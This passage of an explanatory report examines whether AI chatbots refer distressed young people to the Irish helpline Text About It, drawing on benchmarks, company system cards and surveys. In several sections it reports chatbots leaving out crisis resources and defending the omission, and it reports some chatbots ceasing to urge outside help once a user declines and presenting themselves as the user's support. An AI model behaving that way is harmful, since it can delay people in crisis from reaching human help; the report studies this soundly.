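| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 68.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 66.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (lowest score) | Meta | 41.2% | 0.2% |

Many of the differences between the models' scores are too small to mean anything. For example, the researchers could not statistically separate the five models from Claude Fable 5 down to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Length also affects the scores, since a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, more than twice the median for all the models, and dropped from first place to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. Someone in acute distress probably wouldn't read a reply that long. But the adjustment may be too harsh,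 because including a crisis line and a safety plan also makes a reply longer.

These scores cover the whole reply, so they are not referral rates. They also leave out the banners, because the researchers reached the models through the developer interface, with only a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. Someone using ChatGPT or Claude in the company's own app might have seen a helpline in a banner even when the model's reply left it out. We can learn little about Ireland in particular from the results, since the conversations are in English and the resource criteria are based on American services.

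A separate safety system can also fail. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter had blocked it. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and people using the Claude app may never encounter it. The pattern is still worrying because the filter seems to have reacted to angry or chaotic language more than to danger. It produced empty replies in 34.2% of attempts at conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of attempts at conversations about planning suicide. In the newer Fable 5.1, empty replies fell to 1.7%.

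The researchers also investigated why models leave resources out. They showed most of the models two replies, the model's own and one that met a criterion it had missed, and asked which was better to send. The models usually chose their own when they weren't told the criterion, but once told, they could nearly always identify the reply that met it. In 39.4% of the explanations about missing resources, the model explicitly defended leaving them out. This suggests that many omissions come from a different standard for when a referral is appropriate, not an inability to give one. The experiment can't establish which standard is better or what caused the omissions.

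### Long conversations and indirect signs

In DistressBench, models scored 68.5% on conversations with several user messages and 74.2% on single exchanges. Nearly all of the multi-message conversations had just three user messages, though UA.News described them as long. Rein and colleagues do not claim that the models got worse as conversations went on. The longer cases may have been harder, or their criteria more demanding. The scoring also counts only the final reply. In about a fifth of the multi-message conversations in the sample of 200, the model had offered a route to help earlier and did not repeat it at the end. This counts as a failure, although a real user would have seen the earlier suggestion.

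Other tests more closely resemble an evening spent confiding in a chatbot. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage test accounts where the companies offered them. Futurism's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* recounts that the chatbots did fairly well in brief exchanges that mentioned suicide or self-harm explicitly, but that their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations. The tests date from 2025, and the companies have since replaced many of the models.

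In a more recent test, Mpathic, a Seattle company, had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and tried them on six major models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but still struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged gradually, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI oversight, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that ChatGPT and similar chatbots now consistently direct users towards friends, family or outside support when the crisis is obvious. They were much less reliable when users presented their distress as fiction. When users asked for a story or role play about their own death, models often treated a clearly personal request as an ordinary writing task.

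These tests suggest that a chatbot is most likely to refer a young person who states the problem plainly. Someone who hints at it over several hours may get no referral until they say something explicit. The late referrals that helplines in Germany and Hyderabad described fit this pattern. The chatbot did eventually refer the person in all of these cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often a young person gets no referral at all.

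### The companies' own figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If Irish users are typical, that would mean about 150 people for every 100,000 who used ChatGPT in Ireland in a given week. Text About It has about 1,000 conversations a week, and about 170 of them concern suicide if spunout's five-year percentage still holds. If ChatGPT referred even a modest share of its users in crisis to Text About It, the service would be noticeably busier.

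In the same post, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that the model's score on the company's test of self-harm intent rose from 0.874 for the August 2025 version to 0.933 for the October version. OpenAI had also acknowledged that year that its safeguards could weaken in long chats.

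OpenAI has since begun to test for this directly, using simulated users who try to draw the model into breaking its rules over a long conversation. In the self-harm tests reported in *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August system card (a safety report that accompanies a new model), 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model. Violations therefore rose from about one reply in thirty to one in ten. OpenAI designed these conversations to be difficult, so real users should see far fewer violations. It also found no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

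The same system card gives a separate score for users under 18. On difficult self-harm conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the stricter rules for teenagers 98.7% of the time, about the same as before.

The next major model appears to have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports significant gains in conversations where the user's intention is clear only from the whole exchange, and better self-harm results for under-18s. DistressBench did not include GPT-6 Astra.

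Anthropic's recent results are mixed. In a June 2026 system card, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the models receive in its own app, claude.ai. In September, Anthropic reported mixed results again for Mythos 5.1, and again found that these instructions helped. Other companies build apps on the same models with their own instructions, so a young person could get a less careful reply from Claude in one of those apps.

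None of these scores measures referrals. OpenAI's tests check whether a reply contains something its policies forbid, so a kind, harmless message that doesn't mention a helpline would presumably pass. A model could therefore score above 95% on a company's test and still miss many of the actions DistressBench checks for. Rein and colleagues cite an earlier study with the same pattern. The ten general-purpose models it tested did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care.

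### How many users remember a referral

Surveys of users give much lower figures than the tests. Surgo Health, an American public benefit corporation, surveyed people aged 13 to 24 in October and November 2025. In *How Are Young People Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health?*, the study's leader told Hepburn that 41% of those who had discussed mental health concerns with generative AI did not report that it had encouraged them to get professional help. At most 59% therefore reported such encouragement, and for some it may have been a suggestion to see a doctor or therapist, with no mention of a helpline.

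In a survey by the charity Mental Health UK, about one in five people said a chatbot had pointed them to a helpline.

In a third survey, Bridges Sober Living, an American treatment provider, questioned 1,011 adults who had experienced a mental health or substance use crisis. ConsumerAffairs' *41% of Gen Z turn to AI chatbots for support* reports that 34% of those who had used a chatbot during the crisis said it had encouraged them to seek professional help. The figure was 44% in Generation Z, the youngest group, but only about 115 people in that group had used a chatbot. The company also has an interest in showing that people go too long without treatment.

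These results do not necessarily conflict with DistressBench, in which nearly every recognised conversation contained some route to help. The clinicians wrote all of those conversations around suicide and self-harm, whereas a student who asks ChatGPT about exam nerves may not need a referral. Some people will also have forgotten a suggestion, or dismissed a banner without thinking of it as advice from the chatbot. Older models may explain some of the gap, since the experiences people described could go back years. In the Bridges survey, though, everyone had been in some kind of crisis and two-thirds of the chatbot users still recalled no encouragement, which poor memory seems unlikely to explain fully.

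### Missing people at risk and referring too many

A detection system needs a threshold for how strong the signs of danger must be before it refers someone to a helpline. With a lower threshold, it misses fewer people in danger but refers more people who only wanted to talk.

Because most users are not suicidal, even an accurate system will refer many people unnecessarily. OpenAI estimates that 150 in every 100,000 weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a system detects 90% of those 150 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will show a helpline to 135 people who show these signs and about 1,000 who don't, so only about one in eight people who see the helpline will have shown them. If the company lowers the threshold so that the system detects 95% but wrongly flags 2%, it will reach about eight more people who show these signs and about 1,000 more who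 don't. These detection rates are invented, but any system that looks for something rare has the same problem.

Anthropic has said it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone who could use it. That is reasonable, since an unnecessary banner takes a second to dismiss, while a missed crisis could end in a death. Many of the people flagged by mistake may be lonely or anxious, and Text About It welcomes them too.

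Unnecessary referrals still have drawbacks. Someone who wants to talk about a break-up and gets a crisis number may feel brushed off or think they said something wrong. If this happens often enough, they may learn to ignore the message or avoid the words that trigger it, which would make them harder to help if they were later in danger. The two-hour gap between Claude's banners should reduce the annoyance, but the banner may not reappear if someone's condition gets worse an hour later.

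DistressBench measures only one side of this trade-off. Every conversation in it involves someone in distress, so it doesn't test whether a model would give a crisis line to a user who wants help with an essay about suicide in *Hamlet*. A model that added a crisis line to every response would do well on many of the resource criteria, with little penalty. A company that trained its models to do well on such a benchmark could send helplines many people who don't need them.

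A better detector can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones, though this covers all sensitive topics, not just self-harm. Safety summaries could also help, because "I can't do this any more", written the night before an exam, is more worrying if the same person described a suicide attempt a week earlier.

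The threshold also affects who contacts the helpline. If companies lower it, chatbots should send more texters to Text About It, but the additional ones should be calmer on average because they will have shown weaker signs of risk. Spunout described more texters and greater distress, which a lower threshold alone would not produce. Better recognition of indirect signs could produce both, if chatbots now refer seriously distressed people they used to miss.

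## How many young people confide in chatbots, and do they also turn to people?

A chatbot can only refer people who give it some sign of how they feel. In the best Irish survey of young people, 62% used AI tools for personal matters such as stress, sadness and arguments. Researchers elsewhere have reported figures as low as 2.7%, largely because they asked younger people a narrower question. Most users also get support from someone they know, although many don't tell anyone about the chatbot.

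### Surveys in Ireland

According to TechCentral.ie, the insurer Laya healthcare reported in 2026 that 61% of people surveyed in Ireland had used AI for mental health advice and only 45% had seen a mental health professional in the previous year. The figures come from the Axa Mind Health Report, which the polling company Ipsos helped produce for Laya's parent company. AXA's *Mental health* (2026) gives the sample as 19,000 adults aged 18 to 75 in 18 countries, so probably about 1,000 of them were in Ireland. Because the Irish figure excludes under-18s and combines all ages up to 75, it doesn't show how many people of the usual age for Text About It confide in chatbots.

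Laya also offers its members a 24-hour mental wellbeing service, which it promotes alongside the survey. The two groups it compares overlap, although the comparison makes it sound as if people are choosing AI over professionals. The percentages add up to 106, so at least 6% of the sample must have used both, and as many as 45% could have. The period is also unclear. On laya healthcare's *Mind Health Hub*, the 61% had used AI "in the past year", while AXA describes the worldwide figure, also 61%, simply as people who already use AI for mental health matters.

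Another poll of Irish adults produced a much lower figure. In October 2025, three months before the AXA survey began, Ipsos's Irish arm asked 1,005 adults what they do that helps when they are stressed, anxious, depressed or otherwise struggling. Ryan and Chapman (2025), in *IACP Counselling/Psychotherapy & Mental Wellbeing*, report that 3% named AI-powered mental health tools, while 41% named talking to a friend or relative and 13% talking to a counsellor or psychotherapist. The Irish Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, which has an interest in the results, commissioned the poll, but the question itself probably explains more of the gap. It left out anyone who had tried AI and found it useless, and people who confide in ChatGPT may not think of it as a "mental health tool".

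*Can a chatbot care?* (2026), in the University of Galway's student newspaper SIN, reports a poll in which 59.1% of respondents had used chatbots for mental health support. It doesn't give the number of students who answered or explain how SIN found them. There were probably very few, because five other percentages it reports (37.2%, 34.9%, 32.6%, 51.2% and 79.1%) all match whole numbers of people out of 43, and 59.1% is 26 out of 44. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and students who had used chatbots may have been keener to answer. The poll therefore adds little support to AXA's figure of 61%, even though the two results are close.

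When students in the poll sought mental health support from AI, they most often wanted help with decisions, followed by talking through a difficult situation and advice on friendships or relationships. About a fifth (21.4%) used AI for mental health several times a month. One student called it "a quick fix for situations I'm embarrassed to talk about" with the people around them.

The best Irish data on young people are in Ipsos bva's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026), a survey for the French health insurance group Vyv. In January 2026, Ipsos bva questioned 800 people aged 11 to 25 in Ireland, and 1,000 each in France, Germany and Sweden, through an online panel. It set quotas to match the Irish sample to the population by gender, age and region. In Ireland, 89% used AI tools and 62% used them for intimate or personal matters.

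That 62% includes anyone who had asked for advice about stress, conflicts, problems with people close to them, or feeling sad, angry or low. The share who had asked about feeling sad, angry or low was between 35% and 43% in Ireland, Germany and Sweden, and 32% in France. The 62% also includes someone who asks ChatGPT how to make up with a friend, but few of those conversations would lead a chatbot to suggest a helpline.

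CyberSafeKids, an Irish online safety charity, surveys younger children. In 2026, 16% of those aged 8 to 12 and 20% of those aged 12 to 15 chatted with AI or got advice from it, according to the Irish Examiner's *New rules have failed to lower amount of harmful online content*. About one in ten found AI easier to chat with than people they know. A year earlier, when CyberSafeKids surveyed more than 9,000 children, the Cork Independent reported that 8% of the younger group and 10% of the older group chatted with AI or got advice from it.

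The share had therefore doubled, but it would include a child who chats to an AI about football. General use also seems to have doubled among 12- to 15-year-olds, from 36% to 76%, though the first figure is for chatbots and the second for AI of any kind. In both years, just over a quarter of users in that age group went to AI for chat or advice. The increase may come from more children using AI, rather than from users becoming more likely to confide in it.

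### Larger studies in the US and UK

The clearest evidence that more young people are using chatbots for mental health comes from the American research organisation RAND and its partners, including Harvard Medical School. In November 2025 they invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21 to take an online survey, and 1,009 completed it. After weighting the answers to match the US population, they estimated that 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026). The estimate from their comparable 2024 survey was 13.1%.

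That is an increase of 47% in a year. The Harvard Gazette's *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* gives the increase as 60%, apparently by comparing the rounded figures of one in eight and one in five. Frequent use was much less common. Among the users, 42.8% turned to a chatbot at least monthly and 5.8% daily or almost daily, or about 8% and 1% of everyone in the age group. These figures come from only about 200 users, so they are less certain than the overall figure.

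Young adults report more use than teenagers. Researchers from Rutgers and Harvard surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 and found that 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once and 27% had done so in the past month (HealthDay, 2026). In *AI is changing how people seek mental health support*, Ueda-Ballmer (2026) also puts the figure for young adults at about one in three, although hers includes chatbots made specifically for mental health. About 6% of her respondents regularly spent hours discussing their mental health with AI.

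In the UK, Mental Health UK polled 2,000 adults and found that 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. About two-thirds of those users had gone to a general-purpose chatbot, according to The Independent's *Around one in three people have turned to AI for mental health*. At the University of Bath, a quarter of the 2,020 students who answered a survey had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months. But only 9.1% of invited students took part, according to UA.News' *Quarter of Bath students used AI for mental health support*.

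The largest of these samples produced the lowest estimate. The OxWell Student Survey covered 24,132 pupils under 18 in England, with an average age of 14, between February and May 2025. Of these, 662 (2.7%) had used general-purpose AI for mental health support in the previous year, according to UA.News' *63% of teens who sought AI support wanted additional help*. Most of the pupils were in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and the researchers did not choose the schools at random.

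### Why the estimates differ so much

| People surveyed | Date | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, aged 11–25 | January 2026 | Advice on stress, low mood, conflicts or relationships | 62% |
| Ireland, aged 18–75 | January–February 2026 | AI for mental health advice | 61% |
| UK, adults | November 2025 | A chatbot for mental health or wellbeing | 37% |
| US, aged 18–24 | Published November 2026 | A chatbot for mental health support, ever | 34% |
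| US, aged 12–21 | November 2025 | A chatbot for mental health advice, ever | 19.2% |
| Ireland, adults | October 2025 | AI-powered mental health tools, named as helpful | 3% |
| England, under 18 | February–May 2025 | General-purpose AI for mental health support, past year | 2.7% |

Age explains part of the difference between surveys. In RAND's survey, the odds that someone aged 18 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice were 3.65 times those for someone aged 12 to 14. In France, Ipsos bva found a smaller increase with age, from 35% at ages 11 and 12 to 61% at ages 23 to 25. Timing also matters, because use was growing quickly and OxWell finished its fieldwork about six months before RAND's second survey began.

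But differences in age and survey date can't explain the whole gap. If use doubled after the OxWell survey, and 14-year-olds use chatbots half as much as older teenagers and young adults, adjusting for both would raise OxWell's 2.7% to about 11%. That is still well below RAND's figure and even further below the Irish ones.

Question wording probably makes the biggest difference. A pupil who has asked ChatGPT about a row at home counts toward Ipsos bva's 62%, but might not think of it when a questionnaire asks about mental health support. Answers can shift even within one survey. In France, 48% of young people told Ipsos bva they used AI for at least one of four listed personal purposes. But when Ipsos bva asked AI users how often they talked to it about their personal life or sought advice, only 34% answered "never", which implies that about 57% of all young people in France do so at least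 occasionally.

How researchers recruit people also affects the result. Those who sign up to an online panel are probably more comfortable with technology than average, and quotas for age and region don't correct for that. A school survey includes pupils who would never join a panel, but some pupils may be wary of writing about their mental health when the survey comes through their school.

A reasonable estimate is that 62% of young people in Ireland have asked AI about something personal. Probably closer to two in five turn to it when they feel low, and chatbots are most likely to refer this group to Text About It. There is no comparable Irish figure from an earlier year, but if use for mental health has grown in Ireland as it has in the US, the helpline could be getting more referrals even if chatbots are no more likely to suggest it than before.

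### Use is more common among people with symptoms

In the Rutgers and Harvard study, people who had used a chatbot for mental health in the past month were 2.2 times as likely as others to have significant symptoms of depression and 88% more likely to have symptoms of anxiety. A separate study of students linked moderate depression, severe depression, severe anxiety and suicidality each to roughly twice the likelihood of using AI for mental health, according to Neuroscience News.

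The European surveys also found more use among young people who were struggling. At Bath, more than a third of students with very low wellbeing had used AI for support, compared with a quarter of students overall. In the OxWell survey, use was more common among pupils with more symptoms of depression and anxiety, and among those who had self-harmed, been bullied or gone short of food, or who often felt lonely. It was also more common among transgender and gender-diverse pupils.

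Ipsos bva surveyed young people in France using the GAD-7, a seven-question scale on which a score of 10 or more suggests generalised anxiety disorder. Of those who scored 10 or more, 68% used AI for personal matters, compared with 48% of all respondents. This implies a rate of about 40% among those who scored below 10.

All these associations come from surveys that measured symptoms and chatbot use at the same time, so they can't show which came first or whether chatbots make distress worse. HealthDay describes the American result both as users being more likely to have symptoms and as people with symptoms being more likely to use chatbots, and the data fit both descriptions.

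The typical user is also not necessarily in crisis. In Ireland, 33% of the young people in the Ipsos bva sample scored 10 or more on the anxiety scale. Even if all of them used AI for personal matters, they would make up only about 53% of users, so at least 47% scored below that threshold. These surveys compare users with young people in general. Most people who text a helpline are already struggling, so the chatbot users among them are not necessarily more distressed than the others.

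### Most users also have human support

Of the 662 pupils in the OxWell survey who had used AI for mental health, 92.1% had also received support from another source, and 46.1% had used formal services during the year. In the American study of young adults, recent chatbot users were 50% more likely than other participants to have asked friends for advice and 63% more likely to have turned to family. This fits with Ueda-Ballmer's finding that most people would still go to family or friends first.

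The Irish Times' *Young people rely on friends and family over online mental health resources* (2026) reports on an Irish survey in which young people also relied mainly on friends for mental health support, then on parents and youth workers. Youth workers' high ranking may mean that many respondents were already in touch with youth services, and so had more human support than most young people. The Tuam Herald's *Calls for more youth-centred digital mental health supports* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Galway, working with Ulster University, found that young people use digital tools mainly for distraction, grounding and short check-ins, and not as therapy. Those tools include much more than chatbots.

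Nearly as many young people find it easy to talk about their problems with AI as with friends. Ipsos bva found that 57% of its Irish sample said this of AI tools. In Ireland, Germany and Sweden, between 63% and 65% said it of friends, and between 32% and 38% said it of psychologists. Among young people in France with high anxiety scores, 58% said it of AI, 55% of friends and 36% of parents. The gap between AI and friends in that group is small enough to be chance, but the gap between AI and parents is not. A teenager with severe anxiety may therefore find it easier to confide in ChatGPT than in the friends and parents they have.

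The evidence is mixed on whether young people who confide in chatbots are also more likely to consult professionals. In RAND's survey, people who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.89 times the odds of having used a chatbot for advice. The Rutgers and Harvard researchers found recent users no more likely than others to have turned to a mental health professional. The two studies asked about different kinds of professionals, since a family doctor is a physician but not usually a mental health professional. Age may also matter, because parents can take a 14-year-old to the doctor but a 22-year-old has to make the appointment.

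In the Rutgers and Harvard study, recent users had as much contact with professionals as other young people did, even though they were about twice as likely to have symptoms of depression. If the researchers did not adjust for symptoms, this suggests that a larger share of users who need treatment are going without it than of other young people who need it.

Other users talk to a chatbot in addition to getting treatment. Of the young people in France who were seeing a psychologist or psychiatrist, 62% found AI easy to talk to about their problems, compared with 51% of all young people there. They also found professionals easier to talk to than other young people did. Some people may be more willing than others to talk about how they feel, whether to a psychologist or to ChatGPT.

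### Telling nobody about the chatbot

In RAND's survey, 63.3% of users had not told anyone that they used a chatbot for mental health advice. Of all users, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. The question was only about chatbot use, so the answers don't show how many users keep their distress to themselves. A girl might talk to her mother about her anxiety every week without mentioning that she also talks to Gemini.

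If Irish texters are as guarded with volunteers, Text About It will find chatbot referrals even harder to count, although anonymity may make some of them more open.

### Replacing human help or leading to it

These studies are good evidence against the idea that most young people who confide in chatbots have stopped talking to people, but much weaker evidence that chatbots lead anyone to human help. Most of the pupils in the OxWell survey may have had the support of family and friends long before they first used ChatGPT. The researchers would need to know which came first, or follow the same pupils over time, to tell whether chatbots led them to that support.

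A chatbot could also replace one kind of help but not others. Suppose a student feels a little better after a night of talking to Claude and puts off seeing a counsellor. If he also talks to his brother, he would still count as having human support.

The reasons people give suggest that this happens to some extent. Among young people in France who had used AI for personal problems, 40% said it was easier than talking to a real person. Some used it because a psychologist costs too much (19%) or because they didn't dare see one (16%), and both reasons were more common among those with high anxiety scores (27% and 22%). In Galway, according to SIN, students wait an average of two weeks for the university's free counselling, while many private services start at €50 a session. Text About It is free and needs no appointment, so a referral there could suit people who use chatbots for these reasons.

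In the OxWell survey, 63.2% of the AI users who answered a separate question said they would like additional support. This suggests that many would be open to a referral. It doesn't prove that the chatbot failed them, because they might have said the same about any other support they were getting.

In the OxWell survey, 52 pupils had used AI with no other support, and another 57 had used it with other online resources but had nobody offline. Together they were 16.5% of the AI users and fewer than one in 200 of all the pupils. A chatbot's suggestion of a helpline could matter most to them, since they may have nobody else to suggest one.

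## Why would chatbots send more young people, and more distressed ones?

The rise in referrals and the greater distress need separate explanations. Chatbots can send more people to a helpline even if nobody's mental health has changed. They can also send people who are more distressed than other texters without having harmed them.

### More referrals

The number of texters who come from a chatbot depends on four things:

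referred texters = chatbot users × share in distress × share of those shown a helpline × share of those who then make contact

Staff who see chatbot referrals double can conclude very little from that about how young people are feeling. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 young people use chatbots and 10% of them are in distress in a given month. Chatbots show a helpline to 20% of that group, and 2% of those who see it send a text, so the helpline gets 40 referred texters a month. If each of the four factors rises by a fifth, the total doubles to about 83. It also doubles if the share in distress stays at 10% and the other three factors each rise by about a quarter.

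At least two of the factors have probably grown. The American surveys suggest that more young people are confiding in chatbots, and chatbots seem to recommend helplines more reliably than before. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a 2025 study in which the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and his colleagues posed as troubled teenagers. General-purpose chatbots failed to refer them to suitable resources in about a quarter of conversations. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply.

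Some of that difference comes from differences between the tests. Brewster's teenagers included drug users and victims of sexual assault, while every conversation in the 2026 study opened with an explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts, the easiest kind of risk to recognise.

The share of referred young people who contact a helpline is the least certain factor. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Crisis Text Line, found no research on whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, although chatbots had suggested one to some of them. Even if chatbots had referred all 53, a result of zero would be consistent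 with a true rate of up to about 6%.

When so few of the people shown a helpline contact it, a small rise in that share greatly increases referrals. If 3% text the helpline instead of 2%, referrals rise by half. OpenAI's switch to one-click local helplines could plausibly have had that effect.

### Selection: chatbots refer people who seem at risk

Chatbots mainly suggest a helpline when they detect risk, so the people they refer should be more distressed than chatbot users in general. This selection effect can be large.

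In another invented example, a chatbot harms none of its 1,000 users, 100 of whom are severely distressed. It shows a helpline to 65 of these 100 and to 45 of the other 900. If both groups are equally likely to follow up, 59% of the referred texters will be severely distressed (65 out of every 110), compared with 10% of users.

The assumption that both groups follow up equally probably overstates how many severely distressed people text. Nepal's team points to help negation, in which people with the worst symptoms are often the most reluctant to seek help. But even if the severely distressed were only half as likely to text as the other group, they would still make up 42% of referred texters. The selection effect would disappear only if they were 13 times less likely to text.

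In the scripted conversations, a simulated user disclosed a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. Chatbots made a first referral at all three levels, so the severity of the disclosure seems to make little difference to whether they refer someone. They must mostly be selecting between people who say outright that they are suicidal and the much larger group who never mention suicide.

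Severity mattered more after the change of subject, when chatbots brought up outside help again in 40% of conversations that began with a passive wish to be dead and 68% of those that began with an intention to act. People at the highest risk therefore see more referrals, which may make them more likely to follow one.

An Irish study shows how strongly users' distress can vary with how they contact a service. Jigsaw, Ireland's national centre for youth mental health, offers people aged 12 to 25 a course of sessions in person or by video. In 2020 it added Live Chat, an anonymous service in which a clinician answers by text. *Who Seeks Help from Live Chat Services?* (Tibbs and Fitzgerald, 2026) compared 1,313 Live Chat users with 3,604 users of the in-person and video service. Both groups had filled in the same questionnaires, which score distress from 0 to 40.

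| Age group | Live Chat | In person or by video |
|---|---|---|
| 12–16 | 25.97 | 18.08 |
| 17–25 | 22.90 | 17.28 |

These gaps are large, at roughly one standard deviation in each age group. Live Chat users also scored higher on questions about hurting themselves and planning to end their lives. They answered while waiting for their chat to begin, so the service could not have caused their distress.

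Several things besides choice of service could have widened the gap. Live Chat users typed their answers alone and anonymously, while a clinician went through the questions with in-person and video users, who may have held back. The median wait for a first in-person or video appointment was about 63 days in 2020, compared with two and a half minutes for Live Chat, so some people's worst distress may have passed by the time they answered. The data also come from the Covid-19 lockdowns.

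The data end in December 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so they show only that different routes can bring different groups of people to a service, not that chatbots do. The most relevant comparison would be between people who had heard of Live Chat in different ways. Google accounted for 28.6% of users, social media for 19.1% and doctors for 7.2%, but Tibbs and Fitzgerald limited their exploratory comparisons to age and gender, so it is unknown whether people who came through Google were more distressed than those who came through a doctor.

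The main problem with selection as an explanation is that other texters also select themselves, by deciding when to text. A student might see the helpline's number on a poster in September and not text it until a very bad night in March. The people a chatbot refers will be more distressed than those who saw the poster only if the chatbot selects for distress more strongly than people select themselves. That is plausible, because chatbots suggest helplines mostly for suicide and self-harm, while an Instagram post may attract someone worried about exams. But a chatbot also gives the number to people who would never have looked for it, and some of them may be only mildly distressed.

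Selection by chatbots would also have little effect on the average level of distress across the whole helpline. Suppose 30% of ordinary texters are severely distressed, compared with 59% of those from chatbots. If chatbots send one texter in twenty, the overall share rises only from 30% to about 31.5%. Selection could therefore explain why referred texters are more distressed than others, but not why texters in general are arriving in a much worse state.

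Selection can also happen when a chatbot helps. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) describes an imagined girl who can't sleep at 2am because of trouble with a friend. She types her worries into a chatbot, is calm enough to sleep twenty minutes later, and never contacts a helpline. If chatbots settle many of the milder cases, the people who still text will be those the chatbot could not help, and they will be more distressed on average. In the survey by Ajmani's team, 22% of respondents used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested and 16% went to sleep. On its own, this should leave the helpline with fewer conversations, but the total has been growing, so something else must be adding to demand.

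### Delay: people reach a human later

A young person may also contact the helpline later than they would have without a chatbot, after things have got worse. This can happen even if the chatbot gives no bad advice, because the person may find it helpful enough to put off telling anyone else.

In RAND's survey of young Americans, more than 91% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful (Hetter, 2026, *For better or worse, young people are turning to AI chatbots*). Shairi Turner, Crisis Text Line's chief health officer, says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI Has Become a Teen's New Best Friend. Experts Have Concerns* that some teenagers delay contacting a professional because they believe they are already getting enough support. Zuromski's team, from the same organisation, lists such delays among the gaps in the research. Turner and Zuromski's team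 work with people in crisis, so their concern deserves attention, but they have not measured how often these delays happen.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots replace professional help. In a survey by Ueda (2026), 28.4% of the AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional said they had gone less often since they started using AI for the same purpose. Some of them may have gone less often for other reasons, such as recovering, finishing a course of therapy or running out of money.

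Some chatbots stop recommending outside help when a user declines it, which could make the user more likely to delay seeking help. In the scripted conversations, the user first refused by politely saying they would prefer to keep talking to the chatbot. Eight of the 17 chatbots then stopped recommending outside help in at least half of their conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after that first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually kept recommending help through all ten refusals. The chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

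In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped urging outside help after fewer refusals from the user. For the two OpenAI pairs, the number of refusals fell by about half. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from getting it.

A chatbot may keep asking about a user's safety after it stops recommending help. Once the user had refused help, the Claude models asked about safety in more than 90% of their replies, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 2%. Nobody knows which approach leads more people to talk to a human. The scripted user could never change their mind, but a real one might do so after many patient questions, or might leave after repeated mentions of a helpline.

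NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* describes a case that fits the delay hypothesis. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided for months in ChatGPT, which she had told to act as a therapist. Her parents, best friend and human therapist did not know how serious her suicidal thoughts were. ChatGPT suggested professional help and the 988 lifeline, but it is unclear whether she contacted the lifeline.

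Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of this distress to the people in her life. She may be right, but she also describes her daughter as deeply ashamed of her condition, and shame can keep people silent even when they have no chatbot to talk to.

Surveys of people's intentions are no more conclusive. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, surveyed 58 people with significant depression or anxiety. Those more inclined to tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts were less inclined to tell friends, once the researchers adjusted for general willingness to seek help. But there was no such link for professionals, and participants overall still preferred people to chatbots. *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, a small study of Saudi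 women, linked greater use of AI to weaker intentions to seek professional help, though it notes that women already reluctant to see a professional may have turned to AI for that reason.

It is hard to know what each person would have done without a chatbot. About 60% of Text About It's texters say they are sharing their problem for the first time, so people who tell ChatGPT might often have told nobody otherwise. In that case, a referral could bring someone to the helpline months earlier. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 20% of respondents sought professional care after talking to a chatbot and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One described the chatbot as a bridge until they could call their therapist in the morning. But the researchers recruited respondents through the website and newsletter of a mental health charity, so these people may have been unusually ready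 to look for help.

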